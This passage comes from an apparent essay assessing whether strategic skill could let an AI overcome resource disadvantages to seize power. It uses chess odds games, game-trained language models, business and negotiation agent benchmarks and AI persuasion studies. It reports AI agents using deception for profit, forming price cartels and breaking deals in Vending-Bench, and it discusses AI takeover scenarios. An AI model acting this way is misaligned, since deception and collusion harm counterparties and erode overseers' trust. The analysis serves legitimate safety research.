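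Betting markets come close to these conditions. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. According to the Hindustan Times, this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. People hear much less about the programs that lost money, so this is poor evidence of what a typical one would earn. But Alexander points out that a program can search for small errors in hundreds of markets every week, while a person may need hours to find one. When he asked the developer whether he could repeat that return, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

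Most political and military contests are neither numerous nor independent. A country fights few wars in a generation, and if every battle in a war depends on the same mistaken belief about the enemy, the battles are in effect one contest. Automated attacks on computer networks could be much more numerous, but a single security update might stop all of them.

The outcome of one contest also affects the resources available for the next. Suppose two sides fight repeatedly, with the loser of each fight giving one unit of resources to the winner, until one side has nothing left. The standard formula for this "gambler's ruin" problem gives the following chances.

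| Units at the start, better strategist against opponent | Chance of final victory at 50% per fight | Chance of final victory at 52% per fight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 50% | 69% |
| 5 against 20 | 20% | 38% |
| 1 against 4 | 20% | 23% |

The better strategist starts with a fifth of the total in both of the last two rows. When the stakes in each fight are small, a 52% chance of winning each one nearly doubles the probability of final victory, though the richer opponent remains the favourite. The same skill hardly helps a strategist with only one unit to lose, who may be out after the first fight. A weaker but cleverer side should therefore prefer many small contests, and a richer side should try to force a few large ones.

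### Chess engines that give up a piece

In odds games, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the results directly measure how large a material deficit skill can overcome. Special versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, had played more than a million of these games online by December 2025.

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela for prize money. Playing at the club ruled out secret help from an engine. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that without one of its rooks, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

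Results against other opponents and at other speeds show how much these conditions matter.

| What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 1 minute, plus 1 second a move | Average rating 2560 | 178, 2, 0 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 |
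| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Five games in Jerusalem, three against underrated juniors | 1, 3, 1 |

The knight results come from an earlier post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Without a rook, Leela played at a rating of about 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. This drop of nearly 600 points is somewhat larger than the roughly 500-point gap between fast and slow chess in ordinary games, so extra thinking time especially helps a player who starts with more material.

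The Jerusalem report estimates that in games at the slow time limit, a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would be an even match for Leela if Leela started without a rook. If Leela started without a knight instead, its even match would be a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. If this is right, the best players, rated above 2700, should still beat Leela in slow games when it gives up a knight. The estimate for knights rests on very few slow games.

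In March 2026, Leela offered titled players an even larger handicap, giving up its queen for a knight. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela, promised $300 to the first strong player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that at first, with three minutes a game, Leela took more than 86% of the points in about 300 games against masters. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, which helped people a lot because beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

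Leela wins these games by finding moves that are hard for people to answer. Without a queen or a rook, it would lose to perfect play whatever it did, so looking for the objectively best move helps it little. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains, with some stated uncertainty, that developers trained the odds versions against networks that imitate human players. Until a recent change, searching further ahead could make Leela play worse, because it found refutations of its own best tricks that people would probably have missed. An equilibrium strategy protects a player in a sound position, but overcoming a large disadvantage depends on the opponent's mistakes, and Leela needs some model of people to provoke them.

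In Jerusalem, Leela did this by keeping positions complicated. Even with an extra rook, a person had to play almost perfectly to win. By a standard computer measure of accuracy, nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

These results are good evidence that a large advantage in skill can outweigh a large disadvantage in material, at least when opponents have little time. We can't convert them to real conflicts, because nobody knows how many tanks or dollars correspond to a rook. A chess player also has to move on their turn, while a richer country can often refuse to fight and use the time to build more weapons. The extra thinking time in the slow games lowered Leela's rating by hundreds of points, and a government may have months to consider a decision.

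Leela could also keep playing after a loss, and in Jerusalem it lost about one in six of the games it started without a rook. An AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get another attempt.

In other respects, chess may understate what strategy can achieve. A chess player cannot recruit the opponent's pieces, but Alexander the Great got much of the fleet he needed at Tyre from cities that had served his enemy. A side that starts with fewer resources may soon gain more by winning over allies, borrowing money or stealing computing power. The odds games don't measure how good a machine would be at this.

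### Opponents with AI of their own

The human players in these games had to rely on their own judgment. If Leela's opponents in Jerusalem had been able to copy a strong engine's moves, the extra rook would have won them almost every game. Barak and Edelman consider a similar comparison the most important. They accept that an AI with long-term goals might plan better than any unaided person, but they expect it to face people who use powerful "short-term" AI.

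They use "short-term AI" to mean systems for work that people can judge on its own. They argue that an AI with long-term goals could take over only if it were much more powerful than people with such tools, not just people as they are today. They doubt it would be, because developers can train systems on short tasks and because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. They add that engineers may be able to extract useful parts from a long-term system without its goals. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, adopted ideas inspired by AlphaZero and now beats engines trained in AlphaZero's way.

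Human–computer chess teams once seemed to support this view. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the machines. Barak and Edelman write that in the 1990s and 2000s such teams consistently beat engines playing alone.

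The same footnote contains the critics' reply. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human on each team would be unnecessary. If the same happened with strategy in business or war, human leaders would eventually add nothing to their AI advisers' strategies.

This history weakens the claim that human judgment will remain valuable more than it weakens the claim that people with AI could defend themselves. A person who copies an engine's moves is as strong as the engine. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Equal access to good advice can therefore prevent anyone from gaining a large advantage, even if people no longer understand the advice.

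But people who followed every recommendation would in practice have handed over the decisions, much like the directors who had to trust an AI chief executive. Barak and Edelman want leaders to accept only advice they can check. If the best plans have no short explanation, those leaders will sometimes have to choose a worse plan they understand, and an opponent without this restriction will have an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how often such plans beat simple ones, which in turn depends on how predictable the world is.

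The defence also requires an adviser that is about as good as the opposing AI, works quickly enough and serves the people who use it. An AI company might keep its strongest model to itself, leaving others with only weaker advisers. A reader of one of Alexander's drafts suspected that AI companies already take strategic advice from unreleased models, but had little inside information. If all the strongest systems shared the same unwanted goal, using one to resist another would offer little protection.

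Forecasting in 2026 looks more like chess did when human–computer teams were still competitive. Leading forecasters already use AI for research, so the human scores in recent tournaments probably reflect some AI help. Yann Riviere of the forecasting company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional forecaster, and that human judgment still has an edge on questions several years ahead. Nobody has been able to test that edge properly, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas Mantic's competitor FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. A person who reviews every AI forecast therefore soon becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the team, whether or not the review improves the forecast.

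## Whether training language models on games improves them elsewhere

Unlike a chess or Stratego network, a language model can both play a game and draft a negotiating position, so training it on games might also improve the positions it drafts. Researchers have begun to measure whether skill transfers in this way.

Researchers usually take a small language model that anyone can download, train it by reinforcement learning on games alone, and then test it on tasks other than games, mostly mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They compare its scores with those of the same model before the game training and, in the better experiments, with those of copies trained on mathematics or code.

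There is good reason to expect some transfer. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and after the game, training makes everything the winner wrote more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely. If checking the opponent's possible replies one by one tends to win games, the model will do it more often, and may also check cases one by one when solving an algebra problem.

### Self-play with a language model

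In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three text games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a simple trading game, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. The winner scored 1 and the loser −1. Playing first or second can be an advantage, so the researchers adjusted each score by subtracting the recent average for that position in that game. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.4, a win for that player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning.

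Self-play training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Kuhn poker is simple enough to solve by hand, so most of the gain did not require a strategically deep game. Another copy of the model, trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, reached 39.7%, which is more than half of the gain from self-play.

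Liu and colleagues used a separate language model to label their model's reasoning in games and in mathematical solutions. Late in training, their model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematical problems require it. The labels suggest that some habits carried over, but they do not prove that these habits raised the scores.

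### Games compared with mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that reads both images and text. They used a two-player version of the arcade game Snake and a puzzle about whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. In Snake, the model looked at single positions rather than playing whole games, and earned a reward for correctly naming the best and worst next moves.

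The game-trained model's average on three tests of visual mathematics rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. MM-Eureka, which other researchers trained on mathematics from the same starting model, scored 50.1%. On arithmetic questions about scenes full of blocks, the game-trained model improved much more, from 54.9% to 81.7%, but MM-Eureka also reached 79.3%. The game-trained model's largest lead over MM-Eureka, 57.1% to 28.4% in geometry, is probably misleading. MM-Eureka scored 53.1% on one of the two geometry tests and 3.8% on the other, and a score that low suggests a problem with the format of its answers.

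Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *GlyphBench*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, including mazes, dungeon exploration and arcade games, all drawn as grids of text characters. They trained two more copies the same way, one on 100 mathematical problems and one on 100 programming problems. Then they gave every copy 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles.

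| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The copy trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the copy trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. This interval covers only chance variation in the test. Each copy came from a single training run, and another run might reverse the order. With shorter answer limits of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the mathematics copy did better. That copy had also practised repeatedly on the same 100 problems, while the games kept generating new levels, so a larger set of problems might have helped it more.

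The evidence for an improvement over the original model is much stronger, and the improvement extended beyond the puzzles in Reasoning Gym that are themselves games. But it did not extend to every test. On competition mathematics, the score went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On two tests of repairing real software, the score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on the other, and chance could explain both changes.

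### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that two features of ordinary self-play hinder transfer. The first, "domain specificity", is that a reward for winning reinforces facts like "King beats Queen" as much as methods like listing the cases and calculating the expected value of each, though only the methods are useful outside cards. The second, "contextual stasis", is that a game's rules and setting stay the same throughout, whereas each step in a mathematical problem can create new sub-problems that need a different approach.

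They therefore had GPT-4 rate the model's reasoning during self-play, and changed the reward:

adjusted reward = game reward × transferability + 0.2 × development

The transferability rating ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for abstract, well-structured reasoning that appeals to general principles. The development rating ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. If a win is worth 0.6, a model that wins with the best ratings gets 0.8. If it wins by card-specific rules of thumb while its reasoning deteriorates, it gets −0.2, so training discourages what it wrote even though it won.

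The formula works less well for defeats. If a loss is worth −1.4, a model that reasoned abstractly and developed its ideas gets −1.2, while one that used only card-specific rules and developed nothing gets 0. Multiplying by transferability therefore makes the model learn more from games in which it reasoned abstractly, but after a defeat it learns to reason that way less.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games as Liu and colleagues. Its score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 one. Each test has 30 problems, so the model solved three more on each. It also gained about ten points on a programming test. When the researchers removed the development term, the model solved two fewer problems on the 2024 AIME. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4's opinion of good reasoning,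 which the researchers could also have applied to tasks other than games.

### Strategy or better-finished answers

A model can score higher on a test without reasoning better if the length limit cuts off fewer of its answers. In the GlyphBench experiment, the original model hit the limit in 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained copy in 6.5%. If just under half of the answers that were no longer cut off were correct, they would account for the entire gain on Reasoning Gym. Average length also fell, from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that training on mathematics and code also reduced cut-off answers, so the reduction would not explain why the trained copies differed from each other.

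In the Snake experiment, by contrast, answers grew longer as training went on. As a control, Xie and colleagues rewarded the model for matching randomly chosen moves. Its average over the mathematics, geometry and block-scene tests barely changed, from 49.1% to 49.4%, whereas rewarding correct moves raised it to 62.3%. The model must therefore have learned something from the content of the game, not just from practice at writing out its thoughts.

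But some of that content was already close to mathematics. The training prompts included advice such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Without this advice, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 0.3 points instead of 1.7, though most of the gain on block scenes remained.

Results for the same model before further training also vary widely between laboratories. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, Liu and colleagues measured 42.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base and Feng and colleagues measured 50%. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues measured 29.7% in a related experiment, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). The differences probably come from how each team phrased the questions, sampled the answers and graded them. A base model like this one has learned only to continue text, so some of its gain from any further training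 may come from learning to finish an answer and put it where the grader looks.

One attempt to repeat a result partly failed. Liu and colleagues reported that self-play raised the AMC-23 score to 61.6%. When Feng and colleagues ran the published code, the trained model scored 45%, solving two fewer problems than the untrained one. A difference that small could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the gap between 45% and 61.6%. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the rerun scored 42.3%, almost exactly the originally reported figure.

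The experiment by Molfetta and colleagues bears more directly on whether strategy is what transfers. They trained search programs similar to MuZero on four board games, converted the programs' analysis into written explanations, and used these to teach language models. The mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. It still rose to 33.9% when the moves came from a simple rule-following bot instead of the search programs. If good strategy were mainly what carried over, the gain from the much weaker bot should have been much smaller.

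A larger model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, won 62.7% of games it had not trained on, up from 53.7%, while its mathematics score went from 74.9% to 75.0%. Since its board-game play improved without its mathematics improving, a rise in a mathematics score is poor evidence that a model has become a better strategist.

### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

The models trained in these experiments have at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. Liu and colleagues trained five models, and the results suggest that earlier training matters at least as much as size.

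| Model | Type | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trained to reason step by step | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The base models gained 8 to 10.5 points and the other two gained 2 or less. The Llama model started with the lowest score, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. In the experiment by Molfetta and colleagues, a Llama model of the same size gained nothing in mathematics either. Frontier models have already had extensive training in following instructions and reasoning, so they resemble the last two rows more than the first three. A much larger model might still draw more general lessons from a game than a small one can, and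 a much richer set of games might teach it more than three-card poker, but the gains for small base models are not evidence for either possibility.

### Tests against opponents

Mathematics and programming problems do not react to the person solving them, and a computer can check the answers. Premise 3, however, requires bargaining, planning against opponents and judgement when the goals are unclear. Liu and colleagues present competition mainly as a way to improve reasoning and do not claim to have built a better strategist, but they did test their models against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two relevant games are the trading game from training and Truth and Deception, a game new to the models in which one player tries to mislead the other about which statement is true.

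| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in the trading game | Wins in Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 28.7% | 81.6% |
| Trained on the trading game | 39.1% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 33.2% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary version that follows instructions | 46.2% | 75.5% |

The base model, which had no special training on these games, was better at trading than the copy trained only on trading. In Truth and Deception, every game-trained copy scored higher than the base model, which is the most encouraging result here for transfer of the skill. But training on noughts and crosses, which involves no persuasion, helped almost as much as training on trading, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to play any text game competently. When the three copies trained on a single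 game played Truth and Deception against each other, the one trained on trading won 55.8% of its games, which may reflect a small skill specific to dealing with an opponent through words.

Feng and colleagues also tested their model on Truth and Deception. It won 80% against the same Gemini model, compared with 72% for their copy of SPIRAL, but they played only ten matches per game, far too few to show which model is better. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also mention an earlier study, lmgame-Bench, in which training on the puzzle games Sokoban or Tetris made a model better at planning problems and at finding products in a simulated online shop. Those tasks are closer to practical work than algebra is, though neither puzzle game has an opponent.

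Even the trading game differs from most bargaining, because the researchers made it zero-sum by rewarding only the player who gained more. A deal that helped both sides equally was worth nothing to either. Training on this game therefore doesn't reward a model for finding such deals, which are often the purpose of a real negotiation. A better test would train one copy of a model on games and another on mathematics, then have each negotiate with the same people over something that could benefit both sides. The people would also need to give each model a realistic brief, with several aims and no stated order of importance.

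## Language-model agents in business, negotiation and real networks

A language-model agent is a general language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal given in words. A developer can connect the same model to a strategy game, a shop's accounts or a computer network, and describe the task in a paragraph. Such models have played whole games of Diplomacy, forecast nearly as well as professional forecasters and worked out the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

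These agents therefore routinely show transfer of the system, which the classic game programs hardly show at all. It remains uncertain how well they perform when a contest lacks complete rules, a given objective or an accurate simulation that takes little compute. Their ability comes mostly from training on text and on work such as programming, so their successes support premise 3 only on the broadest reading of "successor methods".

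### A long computer game

In the Civilization computer games, each player leads a people from its first settlement to the space age, competing with several others. A player can win Civilization VI in six ways: through science, culture, conquest, religion or diplomacy, or by having the highest score when time runs out. The rules are complete and a computer enforces them, but a game can last more than 300 turns, and a decision may show its effects only many turns later.

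In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) connected four language models to the game through 76 tools, which return only the text the agent requests. For example, to find out whether a rival is close to winning, the agent has to call the tool that reports progress towards victory.

Liam Wilkinson, who built the first version, describes one of the games in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). By mid-game, the agent had the dominant trade network, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had spread to every city on the map over about a hundred turns, and the agent did not recognise the threat until it was too late for any peaceful countermeasure to work. It built two nuclear weapons and levelled the French city of Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, though not by culture. In another game, the agent played as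 India and built a leading science programme while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns, even though the agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

Wilkinson calls this the "sensorium effect". A human player sees the map, the scores and the warning banners without trying to, but the agent gets no information about a danger until it makes the right query.

The agents won 3 of 23 games, all three through science and at a difficulty level that favours neither side. In each of the 20 defeats, checking rivals' progress would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent didn't check in the last 20 turns. The instructions recommended checking every 20 turns, but the agents checked every 30 to 75. The sensorium effect can't be the whole explanation, because in the other 12 defeats the agent did check and still lost.

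The agents also kept a diary of their plans, which let Andrews and colleagues compare what an agent intended with what it did. In a sample of 142 planned actions, the agents carried out 58% within ten turns, counting a half-finished action as half, and 63% within 20. They probably dropped some of the rest because they had sensibly changed their plans, but they also left basic steps undone, such as founding a second city.

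No people played the same scenarios through the same tools, so there is no human baseline. The opponents were the game's built-in players, which experienced people routinely beat at this level. A player facing several equally good rivals would lose most games, so three wins do not show that the agents were weaker than the built-in players. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their makers have since replaced.

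A separate benchmark, also called *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gives a better measure of strategy alone. A language model chooses the overall strategy in Civilization V, while the game's own software moves the units. Each turn the model receives a report that includes progress towards victory, so it doesn't have to remember to ask for it. Over 307 games with eight players each, no model was consistently better than the hand-written rules that normally choose the strategy. The best model scored 1503 Elo points on a scale that sets those rules at 1500, a difference well within chance.

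Chen and colleagues also tested a version that picked its technologies and policies at random, which scored 1339. The hand-written rules would therefore finish ahead of the random version about 72% of the time. Strategy clearly mattered in this game, and the language models showed some strategic skill, but no more than a set of rules that a community of players had refined.

None of these models had practised the way AlphaZero practised chess. One game of Civilization VI costs $31 to $229 in model fees and takes two to eight hours. At the lowest price, a million practice games would cost $31 million. A language-model agent can therefore lack practice even when the simulator is exact.

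### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench to measure whether a model can run a small business for a long time. The agent manages a simulated vending machine, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which covers a simulated year and adds difficulties such as delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Each model's score is its average over five runs.

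The objective is as clear as in a game, since the agent only has to finish with as much money as possible. The rules are less complete, because the agent negotiates with suppliers in ordinary language. In the original version, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, leading models earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with a human baseline of $844. That baseline is a poor guide to what an experienced shopkeeper would earn, because it came from one person's single attempt. Every model's results also varied a good deal between runs, and some runs collapsed after a long time.

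Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes another version of the test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested.

Breaking a price agreement might look attractive because it can raise profit at first. Suppose two vending machines each sell 50 cans a day at an agreed price of $3, and each can costs $1, so each machine earns $100. If one cuts its price to $2.50 and takes 80 of the 100 sales, it earns $120 and the other earns $40. Once the other matches the new price and wins back its customers, each earns only $75. Whether breaking the agreement pays therefore depends on how quickly the rival reacts. In the test, Claude Opus 5 finished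 with the highest average balance, $11,182, so breaking the agreement did not put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead.

Such agreements are also illegal between real firms in the United States. A simulation that leaves out the law can reward a plan that would get a real company heavily fined, much as a faulty military simulator rewarded vehicles for crossing impassable ground.

Newer models have not always scored higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than its predecessors. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had all used deception to make more money. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found no cases of deception. Some of the earlier models' profits may therefore have come from cheating rather than better business decisions, but comparing a few models cannot establish this, because they differ in many other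 ways.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic says it began as a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The first agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic had changed much more than the model. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices with a web browser and keep customer records. One of the most useful changes was a rule that it had to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the agent could keep its promises.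 The improvement was therefore partly due to the people who noticed what was going wrong and wrote better procedures.

Anthropic added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash. Both agents used the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper.

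The customers were the closest thing to opponents, and some of them tried hard to win. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed a particular choice. The agent believed this and ended up announcing that a human colleague called Mihir had become the actual chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

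Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were even less friendly to the agents in their office. Futurism recounts that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

The simulated and real shops differ mainly in the people the agent deals with. A simulated supplier can cheat the agent, but only in ways the designers programmed or the model playing the supplier thinks of. Few designers would have included a rigged vote to name a chief executive. Project Vend therefore tests the objection about unlisted moves more directly than Vending-Bench does, and its agents did badly.

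Anthropic attributes many of the failures to the model's training to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as friends. If that is right, a model with different training might resist the same tricks without being better at planning. Sonnet 4.5 is several models older than Claude Opus 5. The experiment had no human shopkeeper for comparison, and the agent depended on people to approve its purchases, stock the shelves and rescue it from bad deals.

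### Markets where agents bargain for people

In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a team based at Microsoft simulated a market with language models on both sides. Some agents bought meals for customers, and others sold them for restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and one or two other features, such as parking or live music. The simulation scored a purchase like this:

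customer's gain = value of the order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes a customer wants cost $20 on average, the customer gains $22 by paying $18 for the right meal, but loses $15 by paying $15 for a meal missing one of the dishes.

When the software gave each buying agent the three most suitable restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Agents that had to search for restaurants themselves did worse. As the list of search results grew from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

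Most of the models contacted only a few restaurants, and all of them strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A seller who knew this could beat these agents by answering first, without any strategic skill. The experiment had no human buyers or sellers and compared the agents with a computed optimum. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may compare more offers before choosing.

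Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals with each other, and nobody could step in. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

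The objective here was much vaguer than in a game, because an agent had to guess most of its owner's preferences from a short conversation. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which suited his taste but which he probably would not have bought himself.

Anthropic ran the same market four times, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the other runs, each employee had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or on the smaller, weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

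People represented by the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 employees who were represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. A split at least that favourable to Opus would occur by chance about one time in six.

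These price differences are good evidence that a stronger general model can get better terms from a weaker one in an unfamiliar market. Instructions to bargain hard don't explain the differences, since they had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices. Good bargainers also find deals that benefit both sides, and Opus was better at this too, making about two more deals per person.

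Project Deal can't show how either model would do against a human haggler, because versions of Claude did all the bargaining. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive. The people in Project Deal mostly wanted their colleagues to be happy with what they bought, whereas the employees at the office shop had spent months looking for ways to cheat the agent.

### Persuasion against champions

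Cicero planned well but was only about half as successful as people at changing another player's moves. Newer language models are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations.

Each listener rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation with a person or an AI system. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among listeners who had chatted about something neutral.

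| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift towards the position |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
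| AI | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions that everyone argued for, earned a bonus for each conversation and competed for a top prize of £1,000, so they are a far stronger human baseline than Vending-Bench's. The coaching tool let 43 of them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their average improved by only one point, which could be chance.

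The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also reduced the number of factual claims in an average conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were very bad at telling which claims were false. The unrestricted AI seems to have won mainly by saying more, much as AlphaStar benefited from acting faster than any human could. It chose arguments about as well as the best-prepared people did,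 so its strategy was impressive but not superhuman.

Speed is still an advantage for anyone who can use it, and it affected how much people donated. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to work in writing, and they might have done better in person.

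The human persuaders were trying to win, but they never argued against the AI in the same conversation. Each listener heard only one side and had no particular reason to resist. In an election or a lobbying campaign, a rival would answer the AI's claims and might use AI to do so. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

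### Break-ins during tests

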